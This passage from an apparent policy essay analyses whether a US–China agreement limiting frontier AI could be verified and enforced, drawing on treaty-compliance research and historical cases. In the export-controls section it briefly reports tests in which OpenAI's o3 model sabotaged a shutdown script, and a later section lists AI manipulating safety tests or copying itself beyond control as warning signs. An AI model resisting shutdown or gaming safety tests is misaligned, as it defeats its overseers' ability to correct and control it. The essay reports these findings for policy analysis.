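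The left side is the extra gain from cheating before anyone notices. The right side is the loss from punishment, discounted for the delay. Solving for patience gives *dᵏ* ≥ (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *p*).

If *c* = 3, *t* = 5 and *p* = 1, the fraction is 2/4, so *d* must be at least 0.5 when the lag is one period and at least 0.84 when it is four. If the cheater's lead weakens the punishment, so that *p* = 2.5, the fraction becomes 2/2.5 and the thresholds rise to 0.8 and about 0.95.

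These numbers are easier to interpret if each period lasts three months. A government may discount the future because its leaders are impatient, or because they think the race for powerful AI may end soon, after which retaliation would come too late to matter. If only the second reason applies, *d* is the chance that the race is still open three months later.

| Time before the other side responds | Cheater's payoff after punishment | Lowest *d* at which compliance pays | Highest chance of the race ending within a year at which compliance still pays |
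|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0.5 | 94% |
| 12 months | 1 | 0.84 | 50% |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 0.8 | 59% |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 0.95 | 20% |

If the threshold is 0.5, almost any government would comply, even one that saw a 50% chance of the race ending within three months. If it is 0.84, a government complies only if it sees at least a 50% chance that the race will still be open in a year. A government that feared or hoped that the race would end sooner would do better to cheat.

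The lower half of the table describes a cheater that keeps some of what it gained. The forbidden model might help design its successor, or make up for chips that other countries refuse to sell. At 0.8, a government that puts the chance of the race ending above one in five per quarter would cheat even though its rival would catch it within three months. At 0.95, it would cheat if it put the chance of the race ending within a year above one in five. A government that believed powerful AI was close could easily think the chance was that high.

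If the lead is large enough that *p* is as high as *c*, the cheater is no worse off after the punishment than it was under the treaty, so no amount of patience will deter it. The only defence against this kind of breakout is to detect the attempt before it succeeds.

A deeper limit raises the threshold, much as delay does. If the treaty forbids something more valuable, so that *t* rises from 5 to 7, the threshold for a one-period lag goes from 0.5 to 0.67. To bring it back to 0.5, the other side would have to cut the cheater's payoff after punishment from 1 to −1. This illustrates the argument of Downs and colleagues that a more ambitious limit needs a heavier punishment to keep the same government in compliance.

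The calculation favors the treaty in two ways. It leaves out any extra reward for a cheater that is ahead when the race ends, and it assumes that the punishment never stops. With payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 and a one-period lag, limiting the punishment to two periods raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.62. A punishment that lasts no longer than the cheating did does not deter any government that discounts the future at all.

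The condition depends on how leaders see the payoffs and the time they have, not on whether their government respects law. It is the same for a state that openly treats treaties as tools and one that hides it. Leaders of the three powers may differ in how much time they have. An American president must leave office after at most two elected terms, so the retaliation may fall on a successor. Russia's constitution allows Putin to stay until 2036 and China's sets no term limit for Xi, so each has more reason to expect to be in power when the punishment arrives. That would matter little if either man believed the race would be over before then.

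### Noticing, and being sure

Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that enforcement depends on detection, which is easier under some treaties than others. An exporter who loses sales to an illegal tariff has reason to notice and complain, and the exporter's government usually wants to help, so the WTO can leave much of the monitoring to its members. Victims of human rights abuses are often the violating government's own citizens, so most human rights treaties depend on governments' own reports, and governments have little interest in exposing themselves.

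A secret training run that breaks an AI limit harms nobody who could file a complaint, at least until someone uses the model. Governments would therefore have to pay for inspectors, as they do for nuclear non-proliferation. Nobody has yet had to catch a forbidden training run, so any figure for how long detection would take is an estimate.

Evidence may also be unclear when it arrives. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, warns that if states retaliate at every sign of cheating, they will sometimes punish breaches that never happened, and the other side may retaliate in turn. A better strategy is to wait for stronger evidence and then impose a heavier penalty. Politicians dislike this strategy because it makes them look as though they are ignoring violations. Waiting for stronger evidence also lengthens *k* in the calculation above, so a treaty that requires more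 certainty before punishment needs a harsher penalty.

Unpredictable detection helps a little. Suppose the other side has a one-in-four chance of catching a continuing breach in each period, instead of always catching it after four. The average lag is still four periods, but the threshold falls from 0.84 to 0.8 because the cheater risks discovery almost at once. For similar reasons, Graybeal thought that Soviet uncertainty about American intelligence was a good deterrent.

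### Whether treaties change what states do

Researchers can test the enforcement school's suspicion of good compliance records by comparing states that join a treaty with similar states that stay out. If treaties change conduct, the two groups should behave differently afterward.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a useful case because each member decides when to accept its rules on payments. Under Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement, a government promises not to restrict payments for ordinary transactions such as imports, and not to run several exchange rates at once. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had made this promise restricted payments less often than others. Simmons thought that reputation explained this better than pressure from the Fund. Governments kept the promise when others in their region did, since traders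 and investors could otherwise go elsewhere.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same case to argue that the treaty may have done much less. *Screening* is the effect by which treaties attract states that would have complied anyway, so that compliance looks better than it is. A finance ministry that expects to manage without restrictions has little to lose by promising not to use them. Researchers can measure some of the reasons for such confidence, such as a country's reserves, but they cannot measure political will. With a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured reasons of this kind, von Stein found that the legal commitment had little power of its own.

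The Fund's own practice makes screening likely. In 1960 its executive board asked members to make sure, before accepting Article VIII, that they were unlikely to need restrictions in the foreseeable future.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection is a real problem but rejected von Stein's conclusion. A treaty can attract governments that are inclined to comply and then hold them to it when their circumstances change. They also criticised von Stein's method for its strong assumptions about how the unmeasured reasons for signing are distributed. When they compared signatories with closely matched governments that had not signed, the treaty's effect was still about as large as Simmons had first reported.

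The argument depends on statistical choices that most readers cannot judge, and reasonable people still disagree. Markets can also punish breaches of Article VIII quickly, because a government that restricts payments alarms its creditors within days. Secretly training a forbidden AI model would alarm nobody until the secret got out. Even if Article VIII does constrain states, an AI treaty would lack the market pressure that probably accounts for most of Article VIII's effect.

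Screening can help a negotiator. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) distinguishes the difficulty of joining a treaty from the consequences of breaking it. A treaty that is hard to join puts off insincere governments, so joining it is a credible signal. Serious consequences for breach can hold a government to the treaty after its interests change. An American president who takes an AI agreement through the Senate, where it needs two-thirds of the votes, shows more commitment than one who signs it alone. That is good evidence of the president's intentions at the time, but weaker evidence of how an instrumental state will behave five years later.

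Downs tried to measure whether deeper treaties carry stronger penalties. He and two colleagues read fifty multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and five had language too vague to classify. Ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or enforcement in national courts. They scored each agreement for the strength of its enforcement and for how much its members had changed their behaviour since signing, and the two scores correlated at 0.74.

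That is a strong relationship, but the direction of causation is uncertain. Penalties may have made members change their behaviour, or governments may have attached penalties to goals they already meant to pursue. Downs calls the measure of depth crude and recommends scepticism about the data.

He is more convincing when he rejects the argument that punishment must be unimportant because it is rare. A threat that works is seldom carried out, so sanctions may be rare because states have no wish to break a treaty or because they are afraid to.

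The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues. Over ten years, the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, as Hoffman recounted for Democracy Without Borders. About 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, Poirier told Nautilus.

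Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance had the effects their drafters intended, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Among those other treaties, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed promise. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

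The finding about transparency is a problem for the managerial school, which relies heavily on transparency. It suggests that monitoring achieves little if the breaches it reveals have no consequences. An AI treaty would still need monitoring, because a state cannot punish a breach it has not found.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the review. It covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out New START, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty, the closest models for a US-China agreement. Governments also decide which treaties get penalties, so treaties with enforcement may differ from the rest in other ways. The studies found larger effects at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating changes what governments regard as normal, but screening would produce the same pattern, since governments often sign after they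 have already decided to change course.

### Who would do the punishing

Most critics of the enforcement school accept that cheats respond to penalties. They doubt that other states would impose them.

As the Chayeses noted, sanctions also cost the state that imposes them. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter restricted American grain sales to it in January 1980. The Soviets bought more from Argentina and other suppliers, American farmers complained, and Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981. A ban on selling AI chips to a cheating state would hurt chip companies in the same way, and would work only if other suppliers joined in. The ban would also have to cover chips the state could otherwise buy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so it can threaten to withhold only the chips it still sells there.

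A victim may also prefer to forgive. Once the breach is over, both sides in the example above would earn 3 by returning to the treaty and less by continuing the punishment. The cheater can therefore offer to start again, and if it expects the victim to accept, the threat of punishment won't deter it from breaching. Punishing a breach by resuming one's own AI development avoids part of this problem, since a government that wanted a stronger model anyway loses little by building one. But a cheater with a head start has less reason to fear this punishment than any other.

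Downs, like Goldsmith and Posner, expects large groups to punish violations poorly. Drawing on the economist Scott Barrett, he notes that members have less incentive to punish as the group grows. Managerial scholars add that retaliation cannot always be limited to the violator. A government that responds to illegal pollution by polluting more also harms every member that complied.

Barrett's own models suggest that a self-enforcing treaty attracts many members only when it improves little on what they would have done without it. Suppose that cutting pollution costs each country 10 and gives every country in the world a benefit of 4. Three countries can agree to cut, since each gains 12 at a cost of 10, and if one leaves, the other two will stop as well. A fourth would leave, because the other three would keep cutting and it would still gain 12 at no cost. Everyone would be better off if a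 hundred countries cut, but an agreement can hold only three.

Free riding would not be a problem in a bargain between the United States and China, because neither could leave and expect the other to keep complying. The free riders would be third countries that host data centres for whichever power wanted to evade the limit.

Harsh terms could also keep the great powers out. Some scholars argue that penalties discourage states from joining and make members suspicious of one another, so a treaty should start with mild terms and build trust. Downs examined 21 environmental agreements and concluded that enforcement deterred new members less than these critics say. But few of those agreements threatened anything a government considered vital to its security.

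Penalties on non-members can encourage countries to join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol restricts its members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it covers. Barrett at first doubted that the protocol achieved much beyond what its members would have done anyway, but he later gave these restrictions much of the credit for its wide membership.

Governments may also want to face only weak penalties themselves. Downs argues that this is why GATT's enforcement was weak. Ministers wanted free trade in most years, but they knew that in a bad recession the pressure to protect some industry might become irresistible. They therefore agreed to penalties high enough to discourage frequent cheating but low enough to accept when cheating was worth it. The US and China might each want the same leeway over AI, in case a breakthrough made keeping to the limit too great a sacrifice. Occasional tariff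 breaches did bearable damage, but a government would most want to break an AI agreement when doing so would cause the most harm.

Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Those changes can also work against a treaty. Downs and colleagues thought the nuclear non-proliferation regime was weakening because nuclear weapons had become relatively cheaper. The falling cost of training a given model would put the same pressure on an AI limit from the start.

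Their article ends with another option, which is to admit only states that will seldom need to defect. A small group of reliable members could then set deeper commitments and enforce them. That may make sense for trade, where willing countries gain from their agreement whatever outsiders do. It would not work for a limit on frontier AI, because excluding whichever of the United States and China seemed more likely to cheat would leave that country free to race while the other held back.

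## The view that a treaty would bind only one side

Some American strategists think signing an AI agreement with China would be as bad as leaving China out of one, because Washington would keep its promises and Beijing would not. They advise the United States not to accept any limits on AI.

### The case against signing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank sceptical of arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They write that Beijing favours international limits on AI because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American law would make American companies obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did.

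They also point out that China is behind in the strongest models and the chips that run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. A state that cheats learns things from building what the treaty forbids that a complying state doesn't. The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the clearest example, since Soviet scientists spent two decades on work that American scientists had given up.

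Dodge and Hochberg's last argument is that AI gives inspectors nothing to count. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory". They write that states compete over computing time, engineers, electricity and the numerical weights that make up a model, and that inspectors can neither check nor cap any of these. A footnote says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of the two.

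Dodge and Hochberg draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control between rivals must fail. Rivals need arms control because they are hostile, but their hostility also prevents them from agreeing to anything important. According to Payne's *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020), Gray called this the "arms control paradox" and concluded that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". Trachtenberg applies the argument to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), arguing that the United States needs no arms agreements with Britain or France, while China and Russia want to displace it and won't accept limits that stand in their way.

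McBride and Thierer (2025) write in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", which would use American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. Inspectors would need access to models, data and code that competing states would be unlikely to grant. They also write that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened, which would apply to the United States as much as to China.

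Gray's paradox is hard to test, because a sceptic can dismiss any agreement that rivals reach as unimportant. The United States and Russia both met New START's limits in February 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea, so hostility does not always prevent compliance. Trachtenberg's main example is the ABM Treaty, after which the Soviets built up their large missiles faster than ever. The build-up disappointed American hopes for the treaty but did not breach it, because the treaty limited only missile defences.

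The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* answers Gray more directly, arguing that seeking restraint can itself improve relations between rivals. Sibylle Bauer, an arms control researcher, adds that arms control includes exchanging information and building confidence, which hostile states may find useful even when they can't agree on any cuts.

### What American courts enforce

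American law would bind companies more firmly than it would bind the president. Congress would probably have to pass a statute to carry out a cap on training compute, and regulators and prosecutors could then enforce that statute against a company that exceeded the cap. Dodge and Hochberg are largely right about this.

US courts may not enforce a treaty against the government itself. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear weapons, sued the US government in a federal court in California. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and the islanders argued that the United States had not done so. The court dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. In the appeals court's opinion, *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017), Judge McKeown wrote that the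 executive was responsible for carrying out the promise, and that enforcing it would make judges "nanny to the executive". She quoted an 1884 Supreme Court opinion that a treaty depends on "the interest and the honor of governments".

A numerical cap would be more precise than a promise to negotiate, but precision may not be enough. McKeown noted that the Supreme Court treats even the detailed Chemical Weapons Convention as having no force in American courts without a statute. The statute Congress passed to carry out that convention lets the president refuse an international inspection on national security grounds, much as Article 31 of China's Foreign Relations Law might let Beijing do.

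A president can also leave a treaty. Courts dismissed lawsuits against Jimmy Carter for ending the defence treaty with Taiwan and against George W. Bush for leaving the ABM Treaty. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before the United States could begin to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allows members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the Trump administration ignored the requirement. It announced the withdrawal in May 2020 and completed it that November, two months before Joe Biden took office.

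The Justice Department (2020) defended this in a legal opinion, arguing that the president has exclusive authority over such decisions. In 2023 Congress passed a law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the consent of the Senate or Congress. It appears to be the first law of its kind, and it is unclear whether anyone would have legal standing to sue a president who broke it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

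A president could also stay in a treaty but stop enforcing it at home. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, describes how Trump kept postponing enforcement of a law against Chinese-owned TikTok, even though Congress had passed the law and the Supreme Court had upheld it. A president who tired of an AI cap could likewise stop enforcing it against American laboratories.

A breach is still harder to keep secret in the United States than in China, because American engineers can talk to reporters and Congress can hold hearings. A partner of the United States should therefore worry less about hidden cheating by American companies than about an announced withdrawal. A treaty would also need more inspection in China to give both sides the same confidence.

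### Whether the follower gains

A country that is behind could gain from a treaty by cheating, but it could also gain from the limit itself, even if it complied. Suppose the largest American training run uses 10²⁷ operations and the largest Chinese run uses 10²⁶. A common ceiling of 10²⁶ would force American companies to cut back without affecting Chinese companies at first. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would let Chinese companies catch up before it limited them.

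A freeze on each country's stock of advanced chips would have the opposite effect, because the United States has more of them and would keep its lead. Washington would therefore tend to prefer a freeze and Beijing a common ceiling. The naval powers had a similar dispute in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

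Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence suggests that the follower might gain less from a common ceiling than they think. They write that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying, they will advance more slowly once American models stop improving.

They also cite estimates that the American and allied hold on advanced chips has a half-life of five to ten years, and think a ten-year half-life would require much stricter controls. If that is right, a government that expects its lead to shrink has a reason to trade some of it for limits while it still has something to offer. A government that expects to stay ahead, or to reach a decisive advantage within those years, has much less reason to.

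### What went wrong at Versailles

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to treat an AI agreement as Germany treated the Treaty of Versailles. The 1919 treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. It also let officers of the Allied control commissions go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. Germany had to pay for the commissions and supply the workers who destroyed its weapons, under the articles reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*.

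The commissions detected many German violations. In June 1925 the Allies published a report accusing Germany of obstructing inspectors, hiding surplus arms and concealing the military training of young people, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). For a while, the Allies acted on such findings. They were due to withdraw troops from the area around Cologne in January 1925 but stayed a year longer, citing German breaches, and Germany met some of their demands in the meantime.

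The inspectors left in early 1927. They had missed some of the cheating because Germany was training pilots in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors couldn't go. But the *Manchester Guardian* had exposed Germany's secret military cooperation with the Soviets in December 1926, and in March 1935 Hitler openly announced an air force and conscription. The League of Nations condemned him, but in June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35 percent the size of Britain's.

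So the Allies lacked the will to respond much more than they lacked information. Dodge and Hochberg concede that the violations were known but that Germany faced "no consequences that would dissuade it". Ikle (1960) had argued more generally, in the RAND Corporation study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

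The precedent also fits an AI treaty poorly because the victors imposed Versailles on a defeated country that never accepted it as fair, whereas China would negotiate an AI agreement and could refuse to sign. But the failure of will to enforce the terms could easily recur. By the time inspectors found a forbidden model, an American president might prefer a new deal to a confrontation, as the British did in 1935.

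### Denying chips instead

Dodge and Hochberg propose that the United States and its allies deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent, while developing AI as fast as possible themselves. This policy has a real advantage over a treaty because it does not require Beijing to keep its word or even to agree.

Export controls still depend on catching and punishing evasion. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. They think these leaks show that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but the leaks count just as much against export controls. A treaty might let inspectors into Chinese data centres, where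 American export officials cannot go.

The policy also weakens their claim that there is nothing in AI to count. Officials can't keep chips from a country unless they know roughly where the chips are, and if they know that, they can count them for a treaty. Engineers disagree about how quickly and accurately officials could count them.

Gray thought little of supply controls either. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), he compared modern controls on nuclear and missile technology to the Roman emperor Marcian's ban in 455 on exporting weapons to the barbarians. He called the modern controls "inconveniences, but only inconveniences". Chips may be easier to control than swords because very few companies can make the best ones, but on Gray's view a determined rival would eventually get them or make its own.

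Export controls also do nothing to prevent accidents in the country that is ahead. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told the model to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in seven of 100 runs. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that stopping such systems from spreading is very important. They also say the United States must move as quickly as possible, which leaves its own laboratories less time to fix the behaviour.

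### The same suspicion in Beijing

Chinese officials can make the same argument in reverse. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down and said this would eventually require cooperation with China. He also said the United States should keep restricting China's purchases of advanced chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

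Beijing saw an offer to stop near a line that American companies would reach first, while Washington withheld the chips China needed to catch up. Browne compares this with the South China Sea, where China already sees American naval patrols and military aid to its neighbours as containment. American leaders have made this suspicion reasonable. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Trump as saying of the AI race, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period."

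China also has grounds to doubt that the United States would stay bound after an election. A new president taking office in January 2029 could claim sole authority to leave a treaty signed in 2027. A Chinese lawyer could cite most of the American cases above to argue that a treaty would bind only China.

Washington and Beijing cannot both be right about who gains from a given limit, because a cap that helps China catch up does not lock in an American lead. Negotiators can work on that disagreement by changing what they limit. But no choice of limit would remove each government's fear that the other might cheat, and both fears could be justified. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in a Jewish World Review column, warns that without some view of each other's work, leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst".

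### An agreement without trust

Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts most of this suspicion but still thinks a pact could work. Wagman is a lawyer at Harvard's Kennedy School who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. She thinks the two governments need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid, such as AI that copies itself beyond anyone's control or helps someone make a biological weapon.

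Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs could include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing use. When they showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work. She concedes that perfect verification is impossible, and wants to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying becomes the better strategy.

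Wagman's model is partly the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, where she chaired a group on risk. The task force has no treaty and no court. Its members assess one another and publish lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat those countries as riskier. In an earlier essay, Wagman (2026) urged governments to recruit people who have coordinated parties that do not trust one another.

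This works well against small countries that need foreign banks. The task force has never listed the United States or China, though its assessors have found serious gaps in both. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not grant Ukraine's request to blacklist Russia. Its example does not show how anyone would penalize a great power for cheating.

Most of Wagman's warning signs would appear inside a laboratory, so the other government would depend on what the laboratory disclosed. The company or ministry could always argue that a sign had not quite appeared. The leading country would probably see the signs first, and if only its laboratories had to stop, the follower could use the pause to catch up, as Dodge and Hochberg fear. To prevent this, both countries would have to slow down when a sign appeared in either, so Beijing would have to halt Chinese developers if an American model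 showed one.

Wagman and her opponents disagree more about how much verification is enough than about China's good faith. Dodge and Hochberg think that verification is "almost impossible against an adversary regime" and that a government which cares about winning will exploit any gap. Wagman thinks a fair chance of detection is enough, provided that getting caught hurts the violator. Given what happened under the Treaty of Versailles, it is easier to believe that inspectors would find violations than that governments would act on them.

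They also differ about what each government fears. In the earlier calculation, complying was worth 3 per quarter and undetected cheating was worth 5. When cheating took a year to detect, a government complied only if it thought the race had at most a 50 percent chance of ending within that year.

Now suppose the government also thinks that each quarter of forbidden work carries a 5 percent chance of losing control of its own model, a loss it values at 20. Cheating is then worth only 4, and the government would comply even if it put the chance of the race ending within the year at 67 percent. If it thought the risk of losing control was 10 percent, cheating would be worth no more than complying, and the government would have no reason to cheat even if nobody were watching.

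There is some evidence that this fear is growing. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing sees the two countries beginning to converge on AI safety, and cites leaders of frontier laboratories on both sides. But those leaders do not decide what military laboratories do, and a government can share their worry while believing its own engineers would be more careful than the other side's.

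The fear also covers only some of the dangers. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that both countries want AI systems to do what their makers intend. But a model that finds unknown software flaws, or persuades foreign officials to become spies, is also useful to an intelligence agency. Wagman counts catastrophic cyberattacks among the harms that both sides want to avoid. Each government may still want to be able to carry one out, which makes secret work on such a model more tempting.

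## How China, Russia and the United States have kept and left earlier agreements

Dodge and Hochberg predict that Beijing would sign an AI agreement and cheat on it. Chinese officials have grounds to predict that Washington would sign one and leave. The three governments' treatment of earlier agreements offers some evidence about both predictions. If treating law as a tool is enough to make a government break its word, that government should break agreements of every kind. If a government breaks agreements only when the gain is large and others can do little about it, its conduct should vary between agreements even though its view of law stays the same.

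### China and the rulings of the World Trade Organization

China joined the WTO in December 2001, after fifteen years of negotiation and on stricter terms than most members had accepted. By October 2021 other members had filed 47 complaints against it. These concerned 34 separate matters, because several governments sometimes complained about the same measure. Of the 34, 27 had concluded. China settled 15 of those. It fought the other 12, lost each at least in part, and then changed its rules.

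Some of the changes were substantial. China abolished tax rebates that favoured domestic chipmakers, and it ended subsidies for wind turbine manufacturers that bought Chinese parts. It opened the import of books and recordings to private firms, although officials had long considered the state's monopoly essential to censorship. After losing a case to the United States, the European Union and Japan in 2014, it removed its export duties and quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The one clear failure was over films, where China kept its restrictions on who could import them and let in more American films under a separate deal.

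In *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?* (2019), a trade scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that China does "a reasonably good job" of complying with WTO rulings against it, and that a book by the law professor Weihuan Zhou reached similar conclusions. CSIS's *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* is more critical, calling China's compliance mixed and its reforms neither deep nor systematic. In an abstract posted by International Law Reporter (2013), the law professor Timothy Webster accepts that the record is strong but calls it "paper compliance", because a new statute does not guarantee a new practice.

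Webster has a point. China usually took three years or more to comply, and WTO remedies are not retroactive, so a government owes nothing for the years it was in breach. China kept its illegal charges on foreign car parts for about three and a half years, and by the end its car industry was the second largest in the world. It imposed duties on American chicken in 2010, lost the case, investigated again and kept duties until 2018. A year after China lifted its export restrictions on rare earths, the United States and the European Union had to challenge similar restrictions on other raw materials, which China then quickly removed.

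The United States has behaved no better. For years it kept using "zeroing", a way of calculating anti-dumping duties that ignores sales at a fair price and so inflates the duty, despite a series of rulings against the practice. In December 2022 WTO panels found that American tariffs on steel and aluminium broke the rules. The Biden administration, which often praised the rules-based order, said it would keep the tariffs.

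Complying often suited China. The chip rebates mattered little to the industry by the time China ended them, and officials who wanted reform could use a foreign ruling against ministries that did not want it. But giving up export duties on a strategic mineral was a real concession. Complainants could also retaliate with tariffs if China refused to comply, and as the world's largest exporter since 2009, it had a lot of trade to lose.

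Those conditions later changed, and China introduced new controls on rare earth exports. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs, which were hard to reconcile with WTO rules, by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, citing national security. It widened the controls that October. After Trump and Xi met, it suspended the October additions for a year. Licences can restrict supply much as the earlier quotas did. WTO rules include a security exception, and the organisation no longer had a working appeals body to decide whether China's use of it was genuine.

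### The South China Sea and Hong Kong

China has treated rulings and promises about territory very differently. In 2016 the Philippines won a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China refused to take part. It had opted out of arbitration over sea boundaries in 2006, and argued that the case was really about boundaries and the ownership of islands. The tribunal disagreed, and found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea.

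*South China Sea Arbitration at 10* (Nong Hong, 2026) treats state consent as central to the dispute. Consent is China's best argument, but a weak one, because a state that joins the convention agrees to let the tribunal settle any dispute over the tribunal's own jurisdiction. On the award's tenth anniversary, China's foreign ministry still called it "illegal, null and void", the Chinese state outlet Newsgd (2026) reported. That month, a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannon at boats carrying fuel to Filipino fishermen.

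The ruling has no enforcement procedure, and the Philippines is too weak to penalize China by itself. Fourteen governments marked the anniversary with a statement of support (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026). The signatories included the United States, which has never joined the convention, but none of the other Southeast Asian countries with claims in the sea.

*The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* (Bautista and Arugay, 2026) accepts that China "plainly did not" comply, but argues that the award still helped make the law of the sea the region's main framework for contesting maritime claims. China has also occasionally allowed, as a favour, things it refused to accept as obligations. After the Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte set the award aside and visited Beijing in October 2016, Chinese ships let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, where the tribunal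 had found they had a right to fish. The ships blocked them again when relations worsened.

The United States did much the same in the 1980s. Nicaragua sued it at the International Court of Justice for arming rebels and mining harbours. When the court decided in 1984 that it had jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part, and the next year it ended its general acceptance of the court's authority. In 1986 the court ruled for Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Like the Philippines with China, Nicaragua could do little to make the United States comply.

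China's conduct in Hong Kong is harder to excuse, because China negotiated the terms itself. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, it promised that Hong Kong would keep its legal system, its freedoms and a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after the handover in 1997. China broadly kept this promise for most of the first two decades. Then in June 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman described the declaration as a historical document with no practical significance. After the mass protests of 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, bypassing the territory's legislature. In March 2021 it also rewrote Hong Kong's election rules, and Britain declared China to be in continuing breach of the declaration.

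China's lawyers argue that the promises about Hong Kong in the Sino-British Joint Declaration were China's own statement of policy and that Britain has had no say since 1997. But paragraph 7 of the declaration commits both governments to carry out everything that precedes it.

In response to this breach, Britain offered residency to millions of Hong Kong people and suspended its extradition treaty with the city. The United States put sanctions on officials and ended the city's special trade status. Beijing accepted these consequences because it thought its control of the city was in question, and because it needed the city less than before. Hong Kong's economy was equal to about 18 percent of mainland China's in 1997 and less than 3 percent in 2020.

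Beijing would probably regard a limit on frontier AI as a security matter, more like the South China Sea dispute than the trade dispute over chicken duties. But the United States could respond to a Chinese violation by resuming its own AI development, and neither the Philippines nor Britain could make a comparable threat in its dispute with China.

### Russia's reasons

Ukraine inherited part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal and agreed in 1994 to give it up. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion against it, and to consult if any question arose about these commitments. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate the memorandum, describes these terms in Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* (2016).

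In late February 2014 soldiers without insignia took over Crimea. On 4 March Putin told reporters that they were "local self-defence units" and that Russia was not considering taking Crimea (Kremlin, *Vladimir Putin answered journalists' questions on the situation in Ukraine*, 2014). When one reporter raised the Budapest Memorandum, Putin replied that if there had been a revolution in Kyiv, then Ukraine was "a new state with which we have signed no binding agreements". Russia annexed Crimea two weeks later.

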